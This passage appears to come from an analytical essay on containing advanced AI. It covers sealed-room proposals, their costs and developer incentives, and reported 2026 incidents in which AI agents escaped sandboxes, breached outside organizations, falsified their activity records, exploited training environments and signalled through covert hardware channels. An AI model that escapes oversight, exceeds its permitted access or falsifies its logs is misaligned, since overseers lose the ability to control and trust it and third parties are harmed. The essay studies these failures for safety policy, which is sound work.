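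The reply was that nobody can prove such a thing about the world, only about a model of physics, and that a superintelligent AI would probably understand physics better than its designers. It might find that an Alcubierre drive, a hypothetical faster-than-light device, is possible and use one to escape. Cohen accepted that his proof would depend on a physical assumption, and proposed stating it precisely and giving it a probability. The assumption was that a person or an isolated computer, with a fixed amount of energy and a fixed rate of using it, cannot send information in any way that is not on the list. He thought this extremely likely for reasonable amounts of energy.

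Cohen has the stronger argument about the operator. Scientists have thoroughly studied how matter behaves at everyday energies, and a person in a glass box has only the energy in their body. The assumption is less secure for the computer, which in the example above uses a hundred times as much energy as the operator gives off. An AI can also control a processor far more precisely than anyone can control a body. Construction mistakes may be a bigger danger than new physics, since a proof about an ideal room doesn't apply to one where someone has wired a pressure sensor incorrectly.

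### Is the box either insecure or unnecessary?

In the same reply, the critic argued that the box doesn't need to be secure if the AI doesn't want to get out, and that the AI doesn't need to be safe if it can't get out, though it then won't be very useful. The critic thought BoMAI would not want to get out as long as manipulating the operator was easier than escaping, so the room did not need to be perfect. Another remark in the discussion was that an AI is not safe at all if it would be unsafe with unlimited power.

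Cohen answers that the room removes the motive. He wrote that BoMAI lacks goals in the outside world "if and only if the box is secure". BoMAI pursues only reward in the current episode, and the walls determine whether events outside can provide any. Its goals therefore depend on what the walls can stop, though the dilemma treats the two as separate.

The critic still has a point about perfection. A leak helps BoMAI only if BoMAI can use it to start something outside that raises its reward before the episode ends. Anyone who received a message from BoMAI would have to reach the room in time and change the rewards, and breaking in would let air into a vacuum and set off the explosives. A small outward leak might therefore be harmless, but a leak that let outside events affect the reward would restore BoMAI's incentive to influence the outside world, which the room was meant to remove.

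Another commenter wondered whether the room had to work, or whether it was enough for the AI to believe that it did. BoMAI plans according to its beliefs, so a convincing fake might work for a while. But it also learns from experience, so its developers would be relying on it never to notice that the room was fake.

Better walls do little to contain an AI that isn't myopic, because it can wait for the door to open. The dilemma is therefore a fair criticism of a sealed room when nobody has shown that the AI inside is myopic.

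### Does mathematics rule out containment?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible in principle because of the limits of computing. The Max Planck Society, where two of the paper's authors worked, explains in its summary, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world.

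The result builds on the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect harm checker, which could determine for every program whether running it would cause harm. For any program P, one could write a new program that runs P safely and then, if P stops, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when P stops, so applying the harm checker to it would show whether P stops. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every P, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

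This argument is sound for checkers that must work for every program, but it doesn't rule out establishing that a particular program is safe. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), though pessimistic about control, gives the example of a tic-tac-toe program, which people can verify completely by examining its source code. The argument also requires programs that can run forever with unlimited memory, whereas a real computer has a fixed amount of memory and BoMAI's episodes have a time limit. Predicting everything a large AI might do in that time would still be hopeless in practice.

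More importantly, the sealed room doesn't depend on predicting what the AI will do. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* assumes that strict containment requires simulating the AI's program, on input that may be as complex as the state of the world. That assumption fits a guard that examines each proposed action and blocks the harmful ones, but a wall blocks signals without examining them. If the support reduces every possible vibration to less than one bit of information, it does so whatever program is running. The paper's theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a given room leaks, which is an engineering question.

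The impossibility proof matters more once an operator leaves the room with a program written by the AI. The operator might want a guarantee that the program is harmless, and no general method can provide one for every program. The operator could accept only programs simple enough to verify, but would then have to reject many useful ones. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge argued in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the proof doesn't rule out practical work on the safety of future AI systems.

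### How often would the room have to hold?

Some researchers doubt containment for reasons that don't depend on a theorem. Yampolskiy says it is generally agreed that restricted environments, off switches and similar limits on what an AI can do are at best temporary protection against a superintelligence. He adds that partial safety isn't good enough when the possible harm includes human extinction. This judgment concerns methods that only restrict an AI. The sealed room is also meant to change the AI's incentives, so the judgment applies fully only if the room fails to do that.

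*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) collects more than 50 containment measures and arranges them like the defenses of a nuclear power plant. Its four levels are, in order, safe design, systems that limit the AI or detect when it turns against its owners, isolation, and emergency measures outside. In a nuclear plant, most of the defenses are meant to prevent a runaway reaction, and the concrete shell gives weaker protection if they fail. Turchin thinks many independent measures together might well hold an AI of about human ability but perhaps not a superintelligence.

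Turchin expects any containment system to fail eventually, so he recommends using the most capable AI as few times as possible. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous error, the chance of getting through 1,000 uses without one is 90 percent. After 10,000 uses, it falls to 37 percent. This calculation assumes that the risk in each use is independent of the others. But a flaw in the room is present in every use, so an AI that learns from one use to the next may get better at finding it.

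Turchin's advice is also hard to apply to BoMAI, which needs many episodes to learn. The room would have to contain the agent during the early episodes, before the safety theorem's guarantee applies, when the agent might still predict that it could gain something outside.

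## What would containment cost?

Cohen and colleagues call their sealed room "elaborate but well within the budget of a nation or a large company", but they give no price. They are probably right about a single room, if engineers can build one. Besides the cost of construction, the developer has to run the room and its computer, pay the people who work there, and give up whatever the AI could have earned with a connection to the outside world.

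### Building one room

No one has built the room, so its cost has to be estimated by comparison. The closest comparison is a laboratory for dangerous diseases, which also needs airtight rooms. The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Kansas, built for research on animal diseases, cost $1.25 billion. Its main building has 574,000 square feet (about 53,000 square meters), so the cost was roughly $23,000 per square meter. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility*, only 8 percent of the space is at the highest biosafety level. Those rooms have to be airtight at all times, so they presumably cost more than the average.

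If the building around a sealed room covered 200 square meters and cost ten times as much per square meter as the laboratory, it would cost about $47 million. At a hundred times as much per square meter, it would cost about $470 million. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. At that rate, the four companies together spend $470 million in less than six hours.

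The laboratory also shows how wrong such estimates can be. Fortune (2023) put the initial estimate at $451 million, a little over a third of the final price. HDIAC, a US defense information center, counted 17 years from initial planning to completion, and even then the high-containment rooms were not ready for use. The Department of Homeland Security reported in 2022 that construction was complete, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) took over the building in February 2024. But the USDA Office of Inspector General found in *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility's Design* (2026) that the laboratory was still working at only the two lowest of its four biosafety levels.

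Much of the trouble was in proving that the building worked. An outside review in 2023 found no major fault in the design, but it did find problems with the tests and paperwork, including 5 failures, 117 inconclusive findings and 57 missing ones. The USDA has since committed $40.5 million to repairs and a new round of testing. It also incurred $35.3 million in operating costs for high-containment space that was not working as intended.

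The builders of a sealed room would likewise have to show that the seals, pressure sensors and vibration damping worked before anyone relied on them. Delay would also be more expensive than for a biology laboratory, because AI chips go out of date quickly. A computer chosen at the start of a 17-year project would be many generations old by the end.

### Running a model and training one

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that a modern rack of 72 graphics processors costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the land, building, power supply and cooling. One rack could probably run a very large model for a single operator. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, says that a cluster of 100,000 processors needs 130 to 180 megawatts. At that rate, 72 processors need 94 to 130 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as the 10-kilowatt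 computer considered earlier for the sealed room.

At 120 kilowatts, an eight-hour episode would use 960 kilowatt-hours of electricity, about as much as the batteries of a dozen large electric cars hold. The heat would melt about ten tonnes of ice. Relying on batteries and ice would be awkward but possible. Staff could charge the batteries and freeze the ice between episodes, so no power line or cooling pipe would have to cross the wall while the door was shut.

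A training site cannot work this way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers, put Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in operation, at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. Eight hours at that power would melt about 82,000 tonnes of ice. Training a large model can take months, so power has to flow in and heat has to flow out the whole time. Cooling the site with water that warmed by 10 degrees Celsius as it passed through would take about 23 tonnes of water every second.

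Every cable and pipe that passes through the wall could carry a signal out. A program that signaled by raising or lowering the site's power use by 1 percent would change the load by more than 9 megawatts. Engineers could hide the signal with batteries, or with extra equipment that keeps total consumption constant, but they would have to do this for a site that uses as much power as a large power station produces.

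The most detailed plans for isolating a large site come from work on weight security. Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest of the five levels for protecting weights, is meant to stop the most capable nation states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, describes an air-gapped network containing "weight enclaves" for the machines that use the weights directly. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. Shielding blocks radio signals, and dedicated equipment keeps the power line from revealing what the machines are doing. The draft forbids wireless devices. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing bandwidth is meant to prevent anyone from sending the weights out, even if other defenses fail.

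The draft is only a partial guide to containing an AI. It does not yet include measures specific to a misaligned AI, although Thiergart and colleagues say that many of the defenses against spies would also help against one. Some protections, such as guards against intruders, matter less for containment. Others might have to be stronger, such as those that block vibrations the AI might cause deliberately.

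Nevo thinks full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). But ordinary AI data centers already cost that much. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data center at nearly $40 billion, and *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts it at $35 billion to $60 billion. Nevo's figure therefore doesn't show how much isolation would add.

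The cost of the rack allows a rough estimate. Of the $4.5 million, two-thirds pays for the servers, 5 percent for the building, 12 percent for the electrical systems and 8 percent for the cooling. If containment doubled the cost of the last three, the total would rise by about a quarter. For a $40 billion site, that is $10 billion, or 1.4 percent of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026.

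Doubling is only a guess. FAI, an American think tank, reviewed data center security standards and found that they rarely recommend sufficient controls on stray signals outside classified sites, so commercial builders probably have little experience of what these controls cost. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that including security features from the outset is simpler and more cost-effective than adding them later, which is sometimes impossible. A containment rule could therefore cost a company that has already built its data centers much more than it would cost a newcomer.

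Isolation would also restrict where a company could train its models. Thiergart and colleagues require each weight enclave to be in a single facility, and anything too large for its outgoing connection has to leave on encrypted drives. Training across several sites might then be infeasible. They mention a speculative alternative in which the sites train separately and exchange updates by drive once a day. Machines in an ordinary training run typically combine their updates every few seconds or minutes, so this would require a different training method.

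Nevo proposes starting with small pilot sites that run models but do not pretrain them. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The pilot sites could also take in a model found after training to need the strongest protection. Using them for containment would cost much less than isolating the training site, but the model would have spent its whole training outside containment. The risk depends on the stage of training, because a model learning to predict stored text takes no actions, whereas later training often lets it run programs and use other tools.

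### A computer that mostly waits

Electricity and maintenance are a small part of the cost. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $1 billion a year to operate, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* gives $190,000 a year for a single rack. The latter also reports that cloud companies charged $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for a rack in October 2025. At those prices, a rack in constant use pays for itself in about a year.

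A rack in a sealed room would be idle most of the time. If the operator worked 40 hours a week, the rack would go unused for the other 128. The lost rent would be $5 million to $7.7 million a year, more than the rack cost to install. Even during an episode, the processors would sit idle while the operator read an answer and typed a reply. An ordinary data center uses such gaps to serve other customers.

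The developer could put a smaller computer in the room, which would reduce the loss proportionally, but that computer might only be able to run a smaller model. Keeping the room open day and night would also reduce the loss, but it would require more operators.

The building would also cost money to run. GAO reported an estimate that operating the Kansas laboratory and its science program would cost about $200 million a year, or 16 percent of the construction cost. At the same ratio, a $47 million room would cost about $7.5 million a year to run.

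### Paying the people

BoMAI needs a mentor and an operator, and only the mentor's cost falls over time. Cohen and colleagues point out that many copies of BoMAI could share one mentor, who has less to do as the agent learns. A developer satisfied with the results could dismiss the mentor altogether, but would lose any guarantee of further improvement. The operator has to stay except on simple tasks that a program can score, and an expensive room is hardest to justify for those tasks.

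A secure site also needs trusted staff. Under the SL5 draft, only people with the highest of five clearances may enter the protected zone without an escort, and at least two of them must be there at all times. Getting that clearance involves interviews with the applicant and their references. People who hold it are intensively monitored and face restrictions after they leave the job.

Companies may not be able to do all of this, however much they spend. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that SL5 requires air-gapped facilities at secure locations, physical isolation and help from counterintelligence agencies, and that private firms cannot provide these on their own. Even if Cohen and colleagues are right about a large company's budget, the company might still lack the legal powers to vet its staff properly.

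*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a presentation on work at the research organization RAND, describes a design with fixed software, no networking and restricted physical inputs that needs very few people on site. Comer and Young see limited benefit in adding controls to a general-purpose data center, so they favor a custom building. This would reduce the staff inside but would be of little use for the sealed room, because that room's main purpose is to have a person in it.

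Two illustrative calculations show what happens when the number of conversations grows. Neither describes a plan that anyone has proposed.

According to OpenAI in September 2026, ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users. If each of them needed ten minutes a week in a sealed room, they would need 200 million hours a week in total. That would take 5 million rooms open 40 hours a week, or about 1.2 million open day and night, not counting the time needed to seal the doors and pump out the air for each visitor. If each of the 5 million rooms had a computer that cost only a tenth as much as the $4.5 million rack, the computers alone would cost $2.25 trillion, about three times the four companies' planned spending for 2026.

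The second is about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. In its September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said it runs roughly 30,000 agents at once. If each one needed an operator at all hours, the operators would have to work 5.04 million hours a week. That would take about 126,000 people on 40-hour weeks, with no allowance for holidays, sickness or training. At an assumed $100,000 per person, they would cost $12.6 billion a year.

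That is a lot of money, but an industry that plans to spend $725 billion in a year could afford it. The loss of speed would be harder to accept. An agent can write and test code much faster than a person can read it, and BoMAI's operator has to answer at every step. If one operator supervised ten agents, the company would need only 12,600 people, but each agent would spend even more of its time waiting.

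### What a disconnected AI can't earn

How much value an AI loses when it is disconnected varies widely with its task. An AI that helps interpret laboratory measurements needs the data, some reference works and perhaps a few programs, all of which staff can carry in on a drive. An agent that books travel or repairs a customer's website has to act on other people's computers, so disconnecting it removes nearly all of its value, even if the room costs nothing.

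Cloud computing depends on customers reaching machines over a network. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* reports that the three largest public clouds had revenues of about $350 billion over four quarters, from AI and other services combined. A containment rule would affect only the part of that business that used the most dangerous models, but companies expect much of their future income to come from those models or their successors.

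Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as a company approaches fully automated AI research, a frontier model's economic value will come increasingly from research inside the company and less from serving customers. That would make isolation less costly, because the company could do much of this research behind an air gap. Their proposed network can include several data centers and remote offices, all built to the same physical standard, so employees would not have to live near a data center.

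The work would still be slower. The draft forbids programmers from experimenting with code interactively inside a weight enclave, and any code that runs there must first pass testing and receive a digital signature. AI models could run research experiments more freely elsewhere on the isolated network. Data from outside would have to wait in a separate area until software had screened it for hidden attacks, and suspicious files might need a human reviewer. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best screening available is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

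The larger network saves money, but it also weakens containment. Unlike in the sealed room, employees would come and go while the model kept running, and each could carry its influence outside.

### Which uses could pay?

The figures above give a rough price for one episode. The table assumes that the developer spreads the cost of the room over ten years, pays 16 percent of that cost each year for upkeep and staff, and runs 250 eight-hour episodes a year. The cost of the computer is the lowest quoted rent for the rack.

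| | $47 million room | $470 million room |
|---|---|---|
| Room, per year | $4.7 million | $47 million |
| Upkeep and staff, per year | $7.5 million | $75.2 million |
| Computer, per year | $6.6 million | $6.6 million |
| Total, per year | $18.8 million | $128.8 million |
| Cost per episode | about $75,000 | about $515,000 |

These prices exclude the cost of creating the model. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the largest training runs will each cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A developer that had already spent that much could afford a few rooms for questioning the model.

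A pharmaceutical company might pay $75,000, or even $515,000, for a day's work on a question that could save years of research. The company would need several episodes to check the answer, because the operator can reward only what looks good before the door opens, but ten episodes would still cost less than many laboratory projects. A government might pay for help with a defense problem, and a developer might use the room to test a model it did not yet trust. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) recommends air-gapped AI for similar users, including national defense, research laboratories and critical infrastructure, but to protect information rather than to confine the AI.

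This would be too expensive for any mass-market product. A chatbot subscription of a few hundred dollars a year would cover only the first minutes of an episode. Agents that act online couldn't use the room at all, because they need the connections that containment removes.

An earlier assessment, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), was similarly mixed. It compared arguments that a developer could use to show that an AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and rated isolation as practical and strong but weak in scalability. Practicality meant that a developer could make the argument soon, without much new research. Strength was how much confidence the argument could give, and scalability was the extent to which it would still apply to very powerful AI systems.

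Since 2024, whether containment is practical has come to depend more on what the developer wants to contain. A draft standard for air-gapped AI sites now makes isolation easier to plan. Matching a model of fixed ability also gets cheaper with time. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a developer in 2026 could spend less than $10 million to reproduce a model that had cost tens of millions to train three years earlier. But the newest models need training sites that use as much power as a city, and companies increasingly want them to work as agents.

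The low rating for scalability still looks right. A more powerful AI can do more with any remaining channel, including what its operator remembers, and its owner loses more income by keeping it disconnected. Containment costs are hardest to estimate for automated research inside AI companies. This research needs fewer outside connections than a public product, but its value depends on thousands of agents working faster than people can follow.

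## Would developers adopt containment without a law?

The sealed room works only for a myopic AI, so developers who have designed for myopia have a good reason to pay for it. Other developers try to train their models to have good aims, or use software to monitor what the models do, and some doubt that their systems are dangerous. For them, the room is a large expense that adds little safety.

Two careful companies could therefore study the same design and make opposite choices because they rely on different safety assumptions, meaning the claims about a system that its developer's case for safety depends on. The sealed room relies on the assumption that the model is myopic. A company that lets its model use the internet might instead assume that the model has good aims, or that a monitor will catch any misbehavior in time. Each company will pay for the precautions that its own assumption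 makes useful, so some would decline to build the room even if every developer were honest and competent.

### When the room is worth its price

A simple rule makes the choice explicit. A developer who considers only its own losses should adopt containment if

q × d × L > C

- q is the probability the developer gives to the safety assumption being true of its system.
- d is how much containment lowers the probability of a catastrophe if the assumption is true.
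- L is what the developer itself would lose in a catastrophe.
- C is the cost of containment.

The left side is the loss the developer can expect to avoid. To illustrate, let d be 1 percentage point, L be $1 trillion and C be $5 billion. These are not estimates. If the assumption is true, containment saves the developer an average of $10 billion in losses. The table shows how the decision depends on q and on whose losses count.

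| | q | d × L | Expected saving | Worth $5 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who trusts the assumption | 0.9 | $10 billion | $9 billion | Yes |
| Developer who doubts it | 0.05 | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
| Society, if it loses $100 trillion | 0.05 | $1 trillion | $50 billion | Yes |

The second and third rows use the same low probability. Declining to build the room is the right choice for the developer's own interests, but society would gain ten times the cost if the developer built it. With these figures, the developer breaks even when q is 0.5 and society breaks even when q is 0.005. Between those two values, a law could be justified even though the developer has reasoned correctly.

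A developer can also decline containment because it doubts the danger. Containment can at most eliminate the risk of a catastrophe, so a developer that puts that risk at only 0.1 percent expects to save at most $0.9 billion, even if it is 90 percent sure that its agent is myopic. A developer that thinks its other safeguards have already removed most of the danger will reach a similar conclusion.

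The third row needs some caution because, when the possible loss is $100 trillion, any measure that costs $5 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by just 0.005 percentage points. Many measures would pass that test, and some would need the same money and engineers as the room. If spending $5 billion on monitoring were certain to lower the probability by 0.1 percentage points, it would be worth $100 billion to society, twice as much as the room. Society may also bear costs that the company doesn't, such as a years-long delay in getting a medicine. In the example, those costs would have to exceed $45 billion to reverse the third row's result.

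The rule also leaves out how companies estimate q and d. The company making the estimates would have to pay for containment, so it has an obvious reason to choose low values. Most importantly, the rule leaves out what other developers do.

### What rivals change

Competition can raise the cost of containment. Suppose the room slows a company down so much that it loses $6 billion of business to a rival. Containment then costs $11 billion, and even the developer who is 90 percent sure of the assumption should decline, because it expects containment to save only $9 billion. If a law slowed both companies equally, the company would avoid most of that $6 billion loss.

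Competition can also reduce the benefit, and a developer that contains its AI alone could even make the world more dangerous. Customers who leave for an uncontained rival give it more money to build powerful systems. Suppose this raises the probability of a catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points, and that the developer would lose as much in a catastrophe caused by its rival as in one it caused itself. The confident developer now expects to save $9 billion and lose $6 billion, and the $3 billion difference is less than the $5 billion the room costs. For society, the room still has a net benefit of $300 billion before its cost if q is 0.9, but it does $550 billion of harm if q is 0.05, because the room probably doesn't work and the less careful company has gained customers.

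In the 2019 discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Paul Christiano argued that people with a restricted AI adviser would be left behind. He also asked Cohen under what competitive conditions anyone would want to use BoMAI, defining competitiveness as usefulness per unit of computation. Given how much computation BoMAI's exhaustive search needs, Christiano would have bet on a group of people with the same total resources. He argued that if the agent becomes safe only under conditions that make it hopelessly uncompetitive, the safety theorem is a poor guide to any system that people would really use.

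Cohen replied that a practical version would replace the exhaustive search with something faster. He thought BoMAI could eventually be very competitive because he saw it as an ordinary reinforcement learner with unusual starting beliefs. This answers the complaint about computation if someone finds a shortcut that is good enough and safe. BoMAI would still be restricted as an adviser, since even a faster algorithm in a sealed room can't affect the outside world until its operator leaves.

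Another commenter predicted that an AI's owners would have a strong incentive to disable the safety measures and run the system continuously in the real world. AI researchers had long argued that an agent with almost any goal will tend to seek power, because power helps it reach the goal. The commenter thought the owners would show the same tendency, even if the AI itself had no ambitions.

Cohen thought that operators would keep the measures if they believed humanity would be wiped out without them. He added that his algorithm neither created nor increased any pressure to try a dangerous AI. The commenter answered that the problem was rivalry between human operators. Chinese and American operators, for example, each have a reason to take risks before the other does. The commenter thought Cohen had divided a system into two parts, the AI and its owners, and declared one of them safe.

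Cohen then asked what could possibly solve a race between developers besides combining technical proposals with international treaties, and suggested working on the two one at a time. The commenter thought there were many other solutions, from preventing anyone from creating AI to creating so many AIs that they balance each other.

Cohen's reply is convincing for owners who share his beliefs, since the most extreme catastrophes would take their lives as well as their company. But it doesn't apply to owners who think the danger is small, and they are the most likely to remove the measures. It is also weaker for owners who believe in the danger but expect a rival to run an uncontained AI whatever they do. Containing their own AI may then hardly change the chance of disaster, so they might drop the measures in the hope of at least beating the rival.

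### Promises with exceptions

Some of the largest developers have written policies that commit them to precautions no law requires. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. If a model under development reaches the Critical level, the company must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even if it never plans to release the model. An internal group recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the decision.

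This commitment addresses the right stage, because a model can do harm before its release. But it doesn't specify an air gap or any other particular form of isolation. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had gone further and pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a new version of its policy had dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company with a large lead loses little by pausing, so the new policy keeps the commitment only where it is easiest to honor. The change can also be defended on safety grounds. If the company with the better safeguards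 stops and the others don't, the result may be the harmful case in the example above, in which the contained developer loses business to a more dangerous one.

Policies may also fail to cover the models that most need containment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, covers models that OpenAI has released. For models used inside the company, it covers the risk that they get around human oversight, but only "in some cases". Two months after OpenAI published the framework, an unreleased model got around its controls.

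### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their usual safeguards and was relying on controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that these controls failed. The models broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

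The agents were also supposed to be isolated from each other. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an analysis of the reporting rules that applied, reports that 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Some agents falsified the records of what they had done. Ten years earlier, Babcock and colleagues had listed protected log files among the basic requirements for a container.

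OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox on connected machines, the weakest of the four degrees of isolation. On an air-gapped cluster, the agents might still have spread through the machines inside, but they would have had no network route to Hugging Face. Monitoring was incomplete too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's monitoring concentrated on the uses it considered most risky and did not cover every training run and test in which models could use tools.

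Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet from their sandbox in late May, and that an alert in June didn't stop the evaluation. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Babcock and colleagues imagined a similar case, in which an AI breaks out of a video game to raise its score.

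These warnings show another problem with the decision rule, which assumes that a company acts on what its staff know. In May, some people at OpenAI had direct evidence that the sandbox leaked, but the company continued the testing. If OpenAI had revised its estimates at once, it would have concluded that better isolation was worth more than it had thought.

The July incident was one of several. In May, according to LawAI, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. In June, OpenAI agents breached an Australian government health portal. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

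Other developers also had failures. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three Anthropic models had breached three real organizations during cybersecurity tests going back to April. The tests were meant to be harmless but had been misconfigured. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* also lists Google among the companies whose AI has reportedly misbehaved. These reports make it hard to blame the problem on one careless company.

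### The response, and a second escape

After the July breach, OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. New network controls were meant to stop a single break-in from giving a model internet access.

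OpenAI said that the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave a figure only for monitoring, which takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models use while they are being monitored. A company that spent $1 billion on running models under such monitoring would spend about $200 million more on the monitoring itself. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

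OpenAI also built what it calls an offline world, a stored copy of part of the web where models can practice searching, browsing and using applications. But it kept some outside connections. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* says these were for measuring performance, keeping logs and checking identities. Data could also pass into or out of containment through any of these connections.

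On September 20, a configuration error let a model in training get out of the offline world and contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused its most advanced training again, then had teams of its own AI agents look for weaknesses. The agents found flaws in almost every service that still had limited internet access. They also broke out of virtual machines and found ways to signal to each other through shared hardware, the kind of covert channel Lampson described in 1973. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. Training resumed on October 1.

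During the pause, OpenAI proposed a more formal procedure in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28. It said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

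By late October, OpenAI said it was using safety cases to decide whether frontier training and testing could go ahead. It said these safety cases included large-scale attempts by its own models to break containment. If the company does this well, it will have to write down its safety assumptions and the evidence for them. An outsider could then dispute a particular assumption rather than guess why the company thinks a run is safe.

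### Why isolation became affordable

Before these changes, people who knew the work had argued that disconnecting the models was harder than it sounded. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote in September that training uses many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that the engineer still considered the problem tractable.

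Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, was more doubtful. He told Fortune that separating AI data centers from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that he questioned whether the added safety would justify the burden for a company that made the change when its rivals did not.

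OpenAI nevertheless announced on October 23 that it would conduct its frontier training without live internet access. It now says that training and most testing don't need the internet. The offline world seems to have made isolation much cheaper than critics expected, at least for training. A company that has to isolate its models may find ways to do so that it had little reason to look for before. However, Adler was pricing a complete air gap, which is more demanding than what OpenAI adopted.

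OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes sandboxes, virtual machines and "network and cloud perimeters that cut the entire cluster off from the internet". These measures are much stronger than the July arrangement, but the cluster may still be connected to other company computers, so it isn't necessarily air-gapped. OpenAI does not mention shielding against radio signals, and it presumably doesn't require its researchers to live beside the machines.

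The decision rule helps explain why a company might accept this form of isolation and refuse a sealed room. The company only has to believe that a model without a live connection can't damage outside systems during training, which is a much weaker assumption than that the model is myopic. Suppose the company is 90 percent sure of this and that, if it is right, isolation lowers the probability of catastrophe by only 0.2 percentage points, because the model will leave the cluster later. With L still at $1 trillion, the expected saving is $1.8 billion, so the company should adopt any version that costs less.

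Isolation also prevents ordinary breaches, whose costs fall on the company. If each one cost $500 million in repairs, delays and lost trust, preventing two a year would be worth another $1 billion annually. These figures are invented, but losses like these may explain why the breaches influenced OpenAI more than years of argument about catastrophe did. A developer can learn from a breach, adjust its estimates and try again, which it may be unable to do after a catastrophe.

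### How far voluntary containment goes

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted their models without waiting for a law or treaty. OpenAI paused training and disconnected its clusters, at considerable expense. Anthropic said in August that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to InfoCom, it also began limiting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. The two companies compete fiercely, but when rivals take similar precautions at about the same time, each loses less by taking them.

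Both companies acted after their models had attacked real organizations, though, and OpenAI's first set of changes didn't prevent a second escape. Learning from escapes how much isolation a model needs worked because the damage was limited, but it would be unacceptable for a model that could do irreversible harm on its first escape.

The new isolation also covers only part of a model's development and use. OpenAI distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment, and it relies heavily on sandboxing during research because it is least sure of the model's aims then. In the later stages, employees use the models for practical work, and customers eventually run them on their own computers. As the models gain more access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and other controls. It monitors all internal uses that involve tools, but a monitor that raises an alarm after half an hour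 does not block access the way physical disconnection from a network does.

Isolating a model during training and then releasing it is reasonable if the company can test the model's aims before release. This approach would fail if the model behaved well during the tests and badly afterwards. Isolation protects the outside world during the months of training, but any benefit after that depends on whether the company has learned enough about the model by then.

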